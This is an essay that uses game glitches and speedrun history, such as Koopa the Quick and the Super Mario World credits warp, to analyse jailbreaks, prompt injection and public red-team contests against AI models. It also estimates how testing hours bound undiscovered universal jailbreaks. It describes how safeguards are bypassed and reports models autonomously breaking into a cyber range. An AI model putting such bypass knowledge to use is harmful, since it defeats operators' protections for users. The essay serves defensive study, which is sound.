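# What game exploits teach about attacks on deployed AI models

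## Game exploits and attacks on AI models: the background

A game exploit is a repeatable way of gaining something from behaviour that a game's makers did not intend. Players have looked for exploits for decades, and people who use AI models now similarly look for ways to make a model do what its operator (the company that serves it) has tried to prevent. This section starts with a harmless exploit from Nintendo's 1996 game *Super Mario 64*.

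Early in the game, a turtle named Koopa the Quick challenges Mario, the player's character, to a race up a mountain. According to *Footrace with Koopa the Quick*, a page on the fan-written Super Mario Wiki, Mario gets a Power Star, the item players collect to progress, if he reaches the flagpole at the summit first. He may teleport part of the way using a pair of alcoves, but he may not use the cannons. If he jumps into one during the race, Koopa accuses Mario of trying to scam him.

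Players can nonetheless finish this race in zero seconds. The Mushroom Kingdom's *Super Mario 64 (N64)*, a fan site's page on the game, describes how. Mario puts on a cap that lets him fly and takes off right beside Koopa. Coming that close would normally bring up the challenge, but the game delays the message until Mario lands. He drops into a cannon, which fires him to a floating island, and a second cannon there fires him to the mountaintop. The challenge finally appears when he lands beside the flagpole. When the player accepts it, the timer starts and stops at once because Mario is already at the finish.

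Forward, Limmer and colleagues (2024) attribute this to a fault that programmers call "time-of-check time-of-use" in *Super Mario in the Pernicious Kingdoms*, their study of 237 glitches in four Mario games. In this kind of fault, a program checks a condition and acts on the result later, without checking again. Here the game checks whether Mario is near Koopa and finds that he is, but by the time it acts on that result, he is at the top of the mountain and a race no longer makes sense. They inferred this mechanism from what happens on screen, without reading the game's code, though it fits the order of events. If they are right, every instruction ran as its programmer wrote it. Even the ban on cannons held, since it covers only the race and Mario had finished with the cannons before the race began. But the designers' plan failed, because they plainly meant the race to test how fast a player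 could climb.

A zero-second finish earns no star, because the game deactivates Koopa when Mario reaches the flagpole and never reactivates him, according to *Footrace with Koopa the Quick* on Ukikipedia, a specialist encyclopedia of *Super Mario 64*. The player gets only an unbeatable time, which spoiled the contest among players who compete for the lowest reading on the race timer. They now keep separate records without this glitch because it "trivializes the category", as Ukikipedia's *In-Game Timer records* puts it. The best time on that list is 1.73 seconds, from a run that uses other glitches, which the players evidently accept.

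### Glitches, exploits, cheats and speedruns

A *glitch*, such as Koopa's late challenge, is game behaviour that the makers did not intend, usually caused by a software fault. An *exploit* is a repeatable way of using a glitch to gain something. One example is the flight by way of two cannons, which anyone with enough practice can repeat. A *duplication exploit* copies items or money in an online game. A *cheat* is software or hardware from outside the game that gives a player an advantage the rules forbid, such as a program that aims the player's gun.

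Players draw these lines in different places. Backus (2025), in *Players' Perception of Bugs and Glitches in Video Games*, interviewed six players and found that they objected to exploits mainly when someone else suffered. The sample is tiny, but the finding agrees with earlier research that Backus reviews, in which a stricter minority counted even reading a walkthrough as cheating.

Operators have their own interests in which bugs count as exploits. Backus recounts an earlier study of two bugs in one developer's games. One bug let players avoid small in-game purchases and gain an unfair advantage over others, and the developer soon patched it. The other let players gather useful materials with slightly less time and effort than usual. The developer also sold those materials, but the bug did not directly replace buying them, and the developer declared the bug a feature.

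A *speedrun* is an attempt to finish a game as fast as possible under rules agreed by a community of players. *Automating Speedrun Routing* (Groß, Zühlke and Naujoks, 2021) describes how this works on speedrun.com, the main site for speedrun leaderboards. Each game's players set its rules, often by poll, and divide runs into categories. In an "any%" run, the player must get from a defined start to a defined end but can complete any percentage of the game and use any glitch, though the site bans tampering with the hardware. A "100%" run must meet every objective. "Glitchless" runs forbid glitches, so players must decide what counts as a glitch, and Groß and colleagues found no consensus on this.

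An any% run can look nothing like ordinary play. Forward and colleagues describe a run of *Super Mario World* in which a player called SethBling reached the closing credits in 45 seconds without completing any levels.

### Who looks for exploits, and what they do with them

*Glitch hunters* search for glitches, often for speedrunners to use. Both groups have good reason to publish, since speedrunners want records and glitch hunters want credit for their finds. Leaderboards require video footage of a run, so anyone who claims a record with a new trick also reveals it. Speedruns also draw an audience. The charity event Awesome Games Done Quick peaked at 237,523 concurrent viewers in 2020, according to a count that Groß and colleagues cite. However, Forward and colleagues found that much of what glitch hunters know spreads by word of mouth and in private chat channels.

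Economy exploiters want wealth inside an online game, and sometimes real money from selling what they gain. Publicity ruins an exploit for them, because a duplicated sword keeps its price only while such swords are scarce, and the exploit lasts only until the operator notices it. A careful exploiter therefore tells few people and may copy fewer items than the exploit allows.

Cheat sellers want income from paying customers. They have to advertise what a cheat does while hiding how it works from the operator and rival sellers. A flaw they discover is worth more to them the longer the operator takes to fix it.

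Cheat buyers want to win. Most of them discover nothing themselves and don't need to understand what they bought, so the number of people using a cheat is a poor guide to how many could have made it. Exploits also attract people who want to win. One of Backus's interviewees described players who used a bug to "get to radiant as fast as I can", where radiant is a high rank in their game.

One person can belong to several of these groups, but the differences in motive skew which exploits an operator sees. The exploits made public come mostly from people who wanted a record or a laugh, and the people who do the most damage have the strongest reasons to keep quiet.

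### Deployed models and their safeguards

An AI model is a computer program that has learned from large amounts of data how to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. What it has learned is stored in its *weights*, the numbers that determine how it processes an input. A *deployed* model is one that people outside the laboratory can use.

Users reach a *hosted model* only through the operator's servers, by way of an app or a programming interface. They send text and get text back, and the weights stay with the operator. An *open-weight model* is, in the definition of Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, one "whose parameters are publicly available for download". Anyone can then run it and alter it. A company can open a hosted model whenever it likes, but nobody can close an open one. Its developer also loses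 sight of what people do with it, and a repaired version helps only those who choose to install it. (Companies also host open-weight models for their customers. Such a customer is in the same position as any other user of a hosted model, except that they could download the weights and leave.)

A *safeguard* is any measure meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) surveys the main types. Developers can remove dangerous material from the training data, and they train models to refuse harmful requests. Once the model is in use, an operator can watch accounts for signs of misuse and add *classifiers*, which are separate AI systems that judge whether to block a request or an answer. None of these safeguards is reliable alone, so operators combine them in the hope that one will catch what another misses.

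Many of these defences disappear when someone runs open weights on their own machine. The classifiers and account checks are part of the operator's service and do not come with the download. The model's trained tendency to refuse does, but further training can remove it, and Tse and colleagues warn that even harmless retraining for another purpose can weaken it. Teaching a model harmful material it never learned is harder than removing its refusals. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering such material out of the training data can make a model ten times more resistant to malicious retraining than defences added afterwards, though the model may also lose some useful abilities.

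### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A *universal jailbreak* works across many harmful requests. It is the attack most like a good game exploit, because one person finds it and many can use it. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker, who need not be the user, plants text in something the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows it as an instruction.

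Neither game exploits nor attacks on AI models are rare. Bengio and colleagues mention one project that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models from volunteers and other outsiders. In November 2025, the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reported that sophisticated attackers succeeded about half the time when they had ten attempts. That figure is now a year old, and success rates for prompt injection were already falling when it was published.

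The likeness to the Koopa race is weakest in the causes. A programmer could probably fix the race by adding a check, when Mario lands, that he is still near Koopa. Ordinary software often allows repairs of that kind. In SQL injection, for instance, an attacker types a database command into a website's form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by marking the visitor's text as data, which the database will never run. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that language models cannot be fixed this way. A model takes in one stream of text and predicts what comes next, and nothing inside it separates instructions from data. The centre concludes that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated.

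### Six features that may decide what carries over

Forward and colleagues observe that any% runners work much like people who attack computer systems, but with different goals. This similarity is some reason to expect lessons from games to apply to AI models. But a lesson may depend on a feature that games have and models lack, and six seem likely to matter most.

| Feature | Console game such as *Super Mario 64* | Online game | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
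|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players can hold a local copy | Yes | In part | No | Yes |
| The same inputs give the same result | Yes | Often not | Often not | Yes, if the user sets it up that way |
| Old versions stay playable | Yes | Rarely | Only while the operator serves them | Yes |
| Success is easy to recognise | Yes | Usually | Depends on the task | Depends on the task |
| Many players share one world | No | Yes | Not in chat; yes when the model acts on shared systems | Same as for a hosted model |
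| Most harm can be undone | Yes | Often | Often not | Often not |

A local copy of a game lets people practise for as long as they like, with no operator watching and no account to lose. Downloaded model weights offer the same freedom but can be harder to use than a game cartridge. The largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and retrain, as Tse and colleagues point out. Users of a hosted model have to make every attempt on the operator's machines, where the operator can count the attempts. This protection is incomplete, because attackers may be able to study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, as Bengio and colleagues note.

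Tool-assisted speedruns depend on **repeatability**. A player scripts every button press in advance, and the game produces the same result each time it replays the script. Even the random numbers in *Super Mario 64* depend on the player's actions, so players can manipulate them. A chatbot, however, usually picks each piece of its answer partly at random. A jailbreak that worked a minute ago may fail now, so it makes more sense to measure how often an attack works. Someone running a model with open weights can turn this randomness off.

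Players can still use old glitches by playing old versions of a game. The most popular category of *Minecraft* speedrun uses version 1.16.1, from 2020, though the game has changed a lot since. Downloaded model weights, and their vulnerabilities, also remain after a newer version is released. The operator of a hosted model can withdraw a version from everyone on the same day, but an attack on the old version may still work on its successor.

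**Recognising success** is easy in a game when a timer reads zero. An attacker can also easily see when a model has answered instead of refusing, but judging whether the answer is any good is much harder. Bengio and colleagues give the harmless example of a question about prescribing a blood thinner to a 75-year-old woman with several illnesses, where even an experienced doctor would need time to judge the reply. Someone who jailbreaks a model because they lack expertise is poorly equipped to check its answer. Code is an exception because an attacker can run it.

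In a shared game world, one player's exploit affects everyone. When some players duplicate money, for example, prices rise even for those who never copied anything. Chat is mostly different, because one user's jailbreak doesn't change other users' conversations. Models acting as agents are more like players in a shared world, because they send messages, edit files or spend money in places that other people also depend on.

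**Undoing harm** is easy in *Super Mario 64*, where a player whose race is ruined can restart the mission. The operator of an online game can often delete duplicated items, or restore the whole world from a saved copy, though everyone then loses their recent progress. An AI operator can close an account, but it cannot take back instructions that the user has already read. If the model's weights have been released openly, the developer cannot recall the model either. Sites that distribute models can delete their copies, which deters casual users, but anyone determined can still get the model from someone who kept it.

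## Estimating what many users will find that testers missed

Testers have a few months with a game or an AI model before its release, and users then have years with it. Anyone who defends the system has to estimate, from what testers found in their hours of use, what users will find in far more hours. The simplest way is to assume that each hour of use has the same small, independent chance of revealing a given fault.

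### The arithmetic of a rare fault

Suppose a fault has probability p of appearing in any one hour of use. An hour passes without it with probability 1 − p. The chance that T hours all pass without it is (1 − p) multiplied by itself T times, which is very close to exp(−pT) when p is small. So the probability that somebody finds the fault within T hours is

1 − exp(−pT)

If a fault appears once in 10 million hours of play on average, fifty testers working full time for a year have a 1% chance of finding it, because they play for about 100,000 hours and pT is 0.01. If a million people then buy the game and play it for 100 hours each, they play for 100 million hours and pT is 10. The chance that all of them miss the fault is about 1 in 22,000.

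The fifty testers in this example did nothing wrong. They would have to keep testing for 69 years to have an even chance of finding the fault.

Hours of use are a crude measure, because p depends on what people do in each hour. Someone who wants to beat Koopa the Quick has little reason to use a flying cap to take off right beside him, whereas a glitch hunter tries odd things in odd places on purpose. Most people who use a hosted model want help with an email or some code, and their hours add little to the search for jailbreaks. The relevant number is the *adversarial pressure*, the total effort users put into making a system do what its operator did not intend. Operators can only guess at it before release.

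### Why testers don't reach the end of the list

Real software has many faults, some common and some extremely rare. Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999), in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, worked out the consequences of this mix. Each fault obeys the formula above, so its chance of surviving shrinks exponentially as testing goes on. But an earlier study of the bug history of IBM's mainframe operating systems had found that the failure rate of a whole system falls much more slowly, as k/t, where t is the amount of testing so far and k is a constant. Ten times as much testing therefore cuts the failure rate only to a tenth.

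An invented program shows why. It starts with 70 faults: ten that each appear once in 100 hours, ten once in 1,000 hours, and so on down to ten once in 100 million hours. Testers fix whatever they find. About 53 faults remain after 1,000 hours of testing, 43 after 10,000 hours, and 33 after 100,000 hours, so each tenfold increase in testing time removes only about ten more. At every stage, most failures come from faults that appear about once in the number of hours tested so far, because testers have already removed the more common faults and the rarer ones hardly ever appear.

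Brady and colleagues showed that, under assumptions that are often reasonable, no random testing strategy can make the failure rate fall faster than k/t, where t is the time spent testing and k is a constant. Software that has to run for 10,000 hours between failures needs at least 10,000 hours of testing, and usually more.

Their equation also gives a rough forecast for a launch. Suppose that after 100,000 hours the testers are still finding a new fault every 1,000 hours. Multiplying the hours by the rate gives k = 100. Adding up k/t over later hours gives the expected number of new faults between t₁ and t₂ hours, which is k × ln(t₂/t₁). If players put in a thousand times as many hours as the testers did, they would find 100 × 6.9, or about 690 new faults. The forecast will be too high if the supply of rare faults runs out at some point, and test results can't show whether it will. Even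 so, the forecast is a reason not to assume that testing is nearly done because the last month turned up few faults.

The forecast also wrongly assumes that users behave like testers. Brady and colleagues considered a team that runs all its tests on one part of a program. That part becomes as reliable as if the team had spread many times more tests over the whole program, but the bugs elsewhere remain. They concluded that you can learn almost nothing from testers' measurements about how the program will perform for a customer who uses it differently. In their own experience as software developers, a debugging team would quickly reach the point of diminishing returns, and then somebody new to the "tested" program would often find important bugs quite quickly. They suggested having different testers work in parallel instead of one after another.

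A language model looks like a bad case for this problem, since a user can type anything at all and a red team can cover only a sliver of it. (*Red-teaming* means attacking a system with its operator's permission to find weaknesses.)

### Adding people instead of hours

If a fresh tester finds things that a tired team missed, then 1,000 hours from 100 people should turn up more than 1,000 hours from five. *Bug bounties*, programmes that pay outsiders for reporting weaknesses, offer some evidence. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) studied 35 of them on HackerOne, a platform that runs bounties for companies.

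The number of bugs in a programme grew in proportion to the number of researchers raised to the power of 1.10, so a programme with twice as many researchers had about 2.1 times as many bugs. Within a single programme, however, an individual researcher's tenth find was about 70 times rarer than the first. Across all programmes together, the tenth find was only about 11 times rarer. This suggests that researchers had used up what their particular skills and habits could find in one piece of software, and did better by moving on to another. Maillart and colleagues took this as support for the theory of Brady and colleagues.

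This evidence is weaker than the exponent makes it look. The data come from records of rewards, so they probably leave out everyone who searched and found nothing. If everyone counted found at least one bug, the number of bugs will rise with the number of people almost automatically. Companies with buggier software or better pay may also attract more researchers. Researchers also differ enormously in how many bugs they find. In the HackerOne and Facebook figures reviewed in *On Bounties and Boffins* (2019), by the security company Trail of Bits, the 7% of participants with ten or more bugs earned 1,622 bounties, and the other 93% earned 2,523. A bigger crowd may therefore do better partly because it is more likely to include one of these prolific researchers.

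Maillart and colleagues also found that bug reports decline after a programme's launch. In its sixteenth week, a typical programme gets about a third as many as in its first. In the simplest of their models, each newly launched programme also reduced reports to every existing one by about 1.2 in the month of its launch, as researchers left for new targets. A drop in reports may therefore mean only that fewer researchers are looking, and an AI company that sees fewer jailbreak reports than it did last year should consider that explanation before concluding that its model has fewer weaknesses.

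### What speedrun records show about a long search

Speedrunning provides an unusually complete record of many people searching the same systems for years. Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, took the 100 most popular games on speedrun.com and kept every category with at least 50 successive world records. That gave them 1,731 records in 25 categories. They wanted to predict how much each new record would improve on the one before, and their model is

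log log(R_t / R_{t+1}) = α + β log t + ε

Here R_t is the t-th record in a category, α and β are constants for that category, and ε is random noise. When a gain is small, the logarithm of the ratio nearly equals the fraction by which the time fell, so the equation amounts to a *power law*, in which the typical gain is proportional to t raised to the power β.

Fitting the model to the first ten records in each category gave a mean β of about −1.3, which means the typical gain falls to about 41% of its previous size each time the number of records doubles. Fitting it to the first 50 records gave a mean of −0.93, so each doubling cuts the gain to about 52%. For a run that takes an hour, the second fit gives a typical gain of about 35 seconds after the tenth record, 18 seconds after the twentieth and 10 seconds after the fortieth.

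Gains vary widely around these averages. The top of the range that should contain 95% of gains at a given point is about 54 times the bottom. A few of the 25 categories also show a *trend break*, where a record that had been falling slowly suddenly starts to fall fast, and none seems to show two. Erdil and Sevilla left trend breaks out of their model because they had too few to study. Their forecasts were more accurate than assuming the record would never change, but the worst errors came from a handful of very large improvements. A defender would most want to predict these, but they were hard to predict with every method Erdil and Sevilla tried.

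Another of their results is evidence against the lottery model itself. If players make attempts at a constant rate and don't improve on average, each record should take longer to beat than the last. For example, a record that only 10% of attempts would beat takes about ten more attempts to beat. The attempt that beats it will land, on average, around the top 5%, so the next record will take about 20. This example is rough, and the exact calculation has the wait between records growing by a factor of about 2.7 each time. Erdil and Sevilla found that waits stayed level or lengthened slowly, so players were improving, their numbers were growing, or both.

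Glitch hunters probably build on each other's finds. If they do, p rises as they learn more, and a defender who plugs today's p into 1 − exp(−pT) will underestimate what users eventually find.

The shrinking gains are poor evidence that jailbreaks will dwindle too. A finishing time has a floor, and later records can't save the seconds that earlier ones already have. (Where the floor lies is unclear. In the model, an exponent below −1 implies that times level off above zero, while −1 or higher implies that they keep falling towards it, and the two fits lie on either side of −1.) Jailbreaks don't use up a limited total in this way, and the hundredth universal jailbreak can do as much harm as the first. The records also measure seconds saved, not glitches found, so players might be discovering as many glitches as ever, with each one saving less time.

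The exponent also seems to vary by domain. When Erdil and Sevilla fitted a similar model to AI systems' scores on standard tests, they got about −0.57, a much slower decline. Estimating the equivalent figure for safeguards would require counting the effort behind each successive jailbreak of one unchanging system, but operators of hosted models keep changing their systems. The warning about trend breaks, that a long run of small finds does not rule out a large one, carries over better.

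### Contests in which the public attacks AI models

Public contests come closer to measuring what outsiders can do to a model, and the most informative ones report the hours participants spent as well as the results. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran two of these contests and describes them in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025).

The first was a bounty in which Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could use a single jailbreak to get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions from a model protected by a prototype set of classifiers. Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and nobody succeeded. But the prototype also refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run, so Anthropic built a more practical version and let the public attack it for a week in February 2025.

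This time 339 people spent about 3,700 hours, in more than 300,000 chats, trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Four participants got answers to all eight. Anthropic judged that one had a universal jailbreak and another had a borderline one, and it paid $55,000 in total.

All four successes came on the sixth and seventh days. If the chance of success and the effort had been the same every day, the odds of that would be below 1%. Effort surely varied, and Anthropic announced the cash prizes only on the third day. But participants probably also improved as they went, much like speedrunners, because an automatic grader checked whether each answer was detailed enough to count. Anthropic points out that a real attacker would have no such grader. Anthropic also didn't change the classifiers during the week, though in normal service it could have patched them.

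A contest in September 2025 shows how unequal attackers are. HackerOne and Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking exercises, set 11 tasks in which players had to extract protected information from AI systems or make them produce wrong outputs. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports that 504 people registered and 217 solved at least one task. Of those 217, 98% solved the first task, though this means little because players who solved nothing are left out, and 34% solved the last. Of the 124 players who solved ten or more tasks, 73 solved the last one. Of the other 93, 46 tried it and one succeeded.

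Effort is just as uneven. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analyses 400 days of data from Crucible, a site where anyone can practise attacking language models. The data cover 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 tasks. Half of the users made 18 attempts or fewer, while the busiest made 37,698, more than a sixth of the total. Only about 2% of attempts worked, yet users eventually solved 49% of the tasks they took on. In general, attackers who make more attempts are more likely to succeed at least once.

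By 2026 some of this testing had become continuous or automatic. Anthropic now has a standing HackerOne programme for people who think they have found a cybersecurity jailbreak in Claude Fable 5, a model it launched in June 2026. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) replaced human contestants with an automated system, which made hundreds of thousands of attempts on Fable 5 and two other Claude models, covering 7,826 harmful requests. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five AI judges agreed, and the models resisted most attempts.

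### What 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak can show

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said that an outside bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing. The bounty tested classifiers meant to block help with cyberattacks. The discovery model gives a way to check how reassuring that result should be.

If testers find universal jailbreaks at an average rate of r per hour, the chance that they find none in 1,000 hours is exp(−1,000r). This falls to 5% when r reaches 3 per 1,000 hours, or one every two weeks for a single person working around the clock. So finding none is good evidence against any higher rate, at the usual 95% standard, but it can't exclude lower ones. Statisticians call this the rule of three, which puts the upper bound on the rate at about 3/n after n trials without an event.

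A bound of 3 per 1,000 hours is loose. The public had found one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours of attacking the 2025 system, a rate of 0.27 per 1,000 hours. A system with that same rate would pass a 1,000-hour test 76% of the time. To rule out a rate that high, Anthropic would have needed about 11,000 hours of testing without a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic also had evidence from outside the bounty. Quartz (2026) reports that the company, which withdrew the model days after launch, said the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and other outside organisations had spent thousands of hours red-teaming its new models without finding a universal jailbreak. If that means 5,000 hours, the bound drops to 0.6 per 1,000 hours, which is still about twice the 2025 rate.

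Even if the true rate is far below the bound, attackers are likely to find a universal jailbreak once enough of them are trying. Suppose a model's true rate is one hundredth of the bound, or 3 universal jailbreaks per 100,000 hours. A 1,000-hour test would find none 97% of the time, but attackers who spent 100,000 hours on the model would find three on average and have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

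These estimates assume that every tester is equally productive per hour, that each hour is a new and independent try, and that everyone defines success the same way.

Testers clearly aren't equally skilled, so an outsider can learn little from the hours they spent without some idea of who they were. According to the same launch announcement, for example, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had "made progress towards" a universal jailbreak in a brief first look. If only one person in 50 can find one, a bounty with 50 participants has a 36% chance of including nobody who could succeed, however many hours they work.

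The independence assumption fails in two ways. People who attack models tend to start with tricks that are already public, and the tenth person to try one adds almost nothing, so 1,000 hours of testing may cover far fewer separate ideas than 1,000 independent hours would. Attackers also learn by sharing partial successes after release, and the rate they reach in a year may be well above what testers managed in a few weeks. Both errors make the bound look tighter than it is for a defender who wants to know about next year.

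The estimates also depend on what counts as a success. Counting the borderline jailbreak from 2025 doubles that system's jailbreak rate and lowers its chance of passing a 1,000-hour test from 76% to 58%. Counting all four people who got through every question lowers that chance to 34%. The two tests also had different targets: the 2025 participants worked through a fixed list of chemistry questions, while the Fable 5 bounty concerned cybersecurity.

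After restoring access to the model, Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreak severity that treats universality as a matter of degree. Breadth, meaning how many different tasks a jailbreak works on, is one of four scores. The others are how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker could already do, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily an attacker can get hold of it. The scale seems to measure the right things, and it implies that a test report with no universal jailbreaks may still contain some serious ones.

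People can even disagree about whether a jailbreak happened. Kovacs reports in *SecurityWeek* that Anthropic examined outputs one researcher attributed to Fable 5. It concluded that some had not come from that model and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. It is easy to misidentify the source of an output because Fable 5's safeguards pass suspicious requests to an older model, which answers instead.

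An operator could make such claims far more informative by publishing how many people took part, how they had done in earlier contests, how many hours each spent and how close the best of them came.

### Machine hours

The figures so far mostly count human hours, but attackers and testers can now buy machine hours too. On December 1, 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published results from a *cyber range*, a simulated computer network for practising attacks. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the range as the institute's hardest so far, with no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into it without human help in every completed run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its completed runs. The quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and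 about $50 of computing, and the median run cost $168.

The conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup mistake gave the models a head start.

The AI Security Institute estimated that a person would need 20 hours to complete an earlier, easier range. Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete that range in April 2026, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. If the harder network would also take a person at least 20 hours, then $168 bought the equivalent of at least 20 hours of skilled human work, at about $8.40 an hour or less. At $8.40 an hour, a thousand hours, the number claimed for the Fable 5 bounty, would cost roughly $8,400. This conversion is very rough, and breaking into a network is a different task from finding a jailbreak.

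There is more direct evidence that automation helps with jailbreaks. On Crucible, users who automated at least some of their attempts solved 69.5% of the tasks they attempted, against 47.6% for those who worked by hand. Automation appeared in only about 5% of cases. Some of that gap must reflect differences between the users, since people who write programs to attack a model are probably more skilled and persistent than the rest. But in February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In separate work, it found that AI agents succeed at more cyber tasks when they have more computing power.

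Operators search in the same way. OpenAI has used intensive automated red-teaming to find universal jailbreaks and then improved its safeguards against them. On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement against the attacks in the set, but it doesn't show how often people will find new ones.

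A machine hour may also be worth less than its price suggests. A thousand runs of one model probably resemble one tester working for a very long time with the same habits. By Brady and colleagues' reasoning, a different model or a person might soon find what all thousand runs missed. Operators should therefore spread their machine hours over several models and keep some human testers.

Still, the price changes what testing before release can achieve. In the opening example, the players had a thousand times as many hours as the testers, and no studio could hire enough people to close that gap. But an AI company could buy a million hours of automated search for about $8 million, at $8 an hour. Attackers can buy the same hours, so a forecast of adversarial pressure that counts only people will be too low.

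## How players turn an oddity into a reliable exploit

Glitch hunters rarely find a working exploit in a single moment, as the arithmetic of testing implies. Something odd happens once, and it is useless until other players can reproduce it. Someone then usually has to work out why it happens by looking at the game's memory or code. After that, players can combine it with tricks they already know and simplify the result until a human can perform it. A find can stall at any of these stages, sometimes for years.

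### Making it happen twice

Many exploits start with an accident. Particle.news' *Speedrunners Demonstrate First Arbitrary Code Execution in Super Mario Bros* describes how a clip of a crash in *The Lost Levels*, an early Mario sequel, led players to investigate. They eventually made *Super Mario Bros.* run their own instructions and load its ending.

Other accidents can't be reproduced through practice. Forward and colleagues mention a speedrunner who got through a level of *Super Mario 64* thanks to what players believe was a cosmic ray flipping one bit of the console's memory. According to their study, glitch hunters mostly use reverse engineering and try to recreate isolated reports, but sometimes they just repeat the same actions in case something breaks.

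The "barrier skip" in *The Legend of Zelda: The Wind Waker* shows how long this stage can last. Early in the game, the hero, Link, finds a magical barrier across the bridge to the final area. Players suspected there was a way through. Kotaku's *Wind Waker Speedrunner Finds Glitch People Thought Was Impossible* reports that by August 2016 they had been searching for half a decade and had offered a bounty of at least $800. Because they had seen many faked videos, they were sceptical when a speedrunner called Girtana1 posted footage of Link on the far side that didn't show the crossing itself. Their reaction led him to take it down.

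Another runner, LinkOscuro, then got through in the high-definition remake, and people had to accept that it was possible, but nobody could do it on purpose. In early 2017, Girtana1 crossed the barrier again while running unofficial software that logged his controller inputs. Kotaku's *One Glitch Just Completely Changed Wind Waker HD Speedrunning* reports that runners studied those inputs and soon had a fairly consistent method, lining Link up with a nearby wall and sliding him into the barrier at high speed. The first completed run to use it beat the old any% record by nearly 30 seconds.

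Players found no way to skip the barrier in the original GameCube version until 2019, 17 years after the game came out. The method from the remake doesn't work there because it needs a speed that Link can reach only with a glitch the original lacks. Zelda Dungeon's *Wind Waker Barrier Skip Finally Discovered* credits several players with the solution. According to Kotaku Australia, Link fires so many arrows inside the castle that the game starts removing other objects to free up memory. When he walks outside, the barrier isn't there.

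So the players' hunch had been right about both versions, and years of failure had been weak evidence against it. An AI company that can't reproduce a reported jailbreak should likewise treat its failure as weak evidence that the jailbreak doesn't work. The *Wind Waker* players lacked a record of the inputs for months, but the operator of a hosted model can keep the exact text of every conversation.

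### What an emulator adds

An *emulator* is a program that imitates a console on an ordinary computer. It lets a player freeze the game, save its exact state, return to that state as often as they like, and read the game's memory at every step. A player can also save the scripted button presses of a tool-assisted run as a file for others to replay.

Such a file got the credits warp, the best-known exploit in *Super Mario World*, through its first stage almost at once. A player called anta found a way to jump from an early level straight to the ending, and published the input file with notes in Japanese. Masterjun recalls in *Submission #3413* that other makers of tool-assisted runs had to work out for themselves what was happening. With the file, they could reproduce the glitch at will long before they understood it, whereas nobody could reproduce what Girtana1's first video showed from the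 video alone.

One of them, p4plus2, found the cause. The game gives each *sprite* (a moving object, such as an enemy, a shell or Mario's dinosaur Yoshi) a numbered slot, and a table in memory holds the horizontal position of the sprite in each slot. When Yoshi spits something out, the game writes its new position at

start of the table + slot number

The table starts at address 228 in decimal. The glitch left Yoshi holding a sprite with slot number 255, which doesn't exist, so the game wrote to address 228 + 255 = 483. That address belongs to the *stack*, where the processor stores which part of the program to return to when it finishes a task. The number written there depends on where Yoshi is standing, so a player can choose where the processor goes next by putting Yoshi in exactly the right place.

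The explanation made the exploit controllable, but not easy. On its new path, the processor treated various data as instructions, including the screen positions of a puff of smoke and of Mario's cape, and many of these values had to be exact. The game's random numbers also had to have exact values, and they change only when certain events occur. Masterjun's run had to change them 1,197 times. A flopping fish changes them three times per bounce, so the run waits for 396 bounces and gets the other nine changes from nine turtles.

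An exploit that works on an emulator can also fail on a real console. Masterjun's later route, which he describes on TASVideos, a site that collects tool-assisted runs, used the same glitch as a run by a player called antaasas. That earlier run depended on a bug in the emulator and didn't work on a real console. Similarly, an attack developed on an open-weight model may fail on a hosted one, because the open-weight model may have weaknesses that the hosted one lacks.

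Masterjun's new route worked on a console but was impractical to perform by hand. It needed a three-byte instruction to appear in the table the console uses to position what it draws. Two of the bytes were a sprite's horizontal and vertical positions, which a player can control. The third was the number of the sprite's current picture, which a player can hardly control, so he had to find a sprite whose picture already had the right number. He used a switch from the end of the level. To get the switch into the correct slot, he filled other slots with five Yoshis, four of which he later had to sacrifice.

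### The credits warp, from sprite positions to the ending

The version that people could perform began with a different trigger. Hackaday's *Reprogramming Super Mario World from Inside* (2015) credits a player called Jeffw356 with discovering this way of beating the game, on an emulator. In January 2015 SethBling did it on an ordinary Super Nintendo, in 5 minutes 59.6 seconds. The chain goes like this:

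1. The player moves certain objects, such as turtle shells, to exact positions in the level. Each position is a number in the game's memory, so the player is in effect typing a short program.
2. Yoshi starts to eat a coin. Mario jumps off and collects the same coin at the same moment. The game now has a record that Yoshi's mouth is full, but the slot it points to is empty.
3. An enemy called Chargin' Chuck appears just then and takes the empty slot. As far as the game's records go, Yoshi is holding Chuck.
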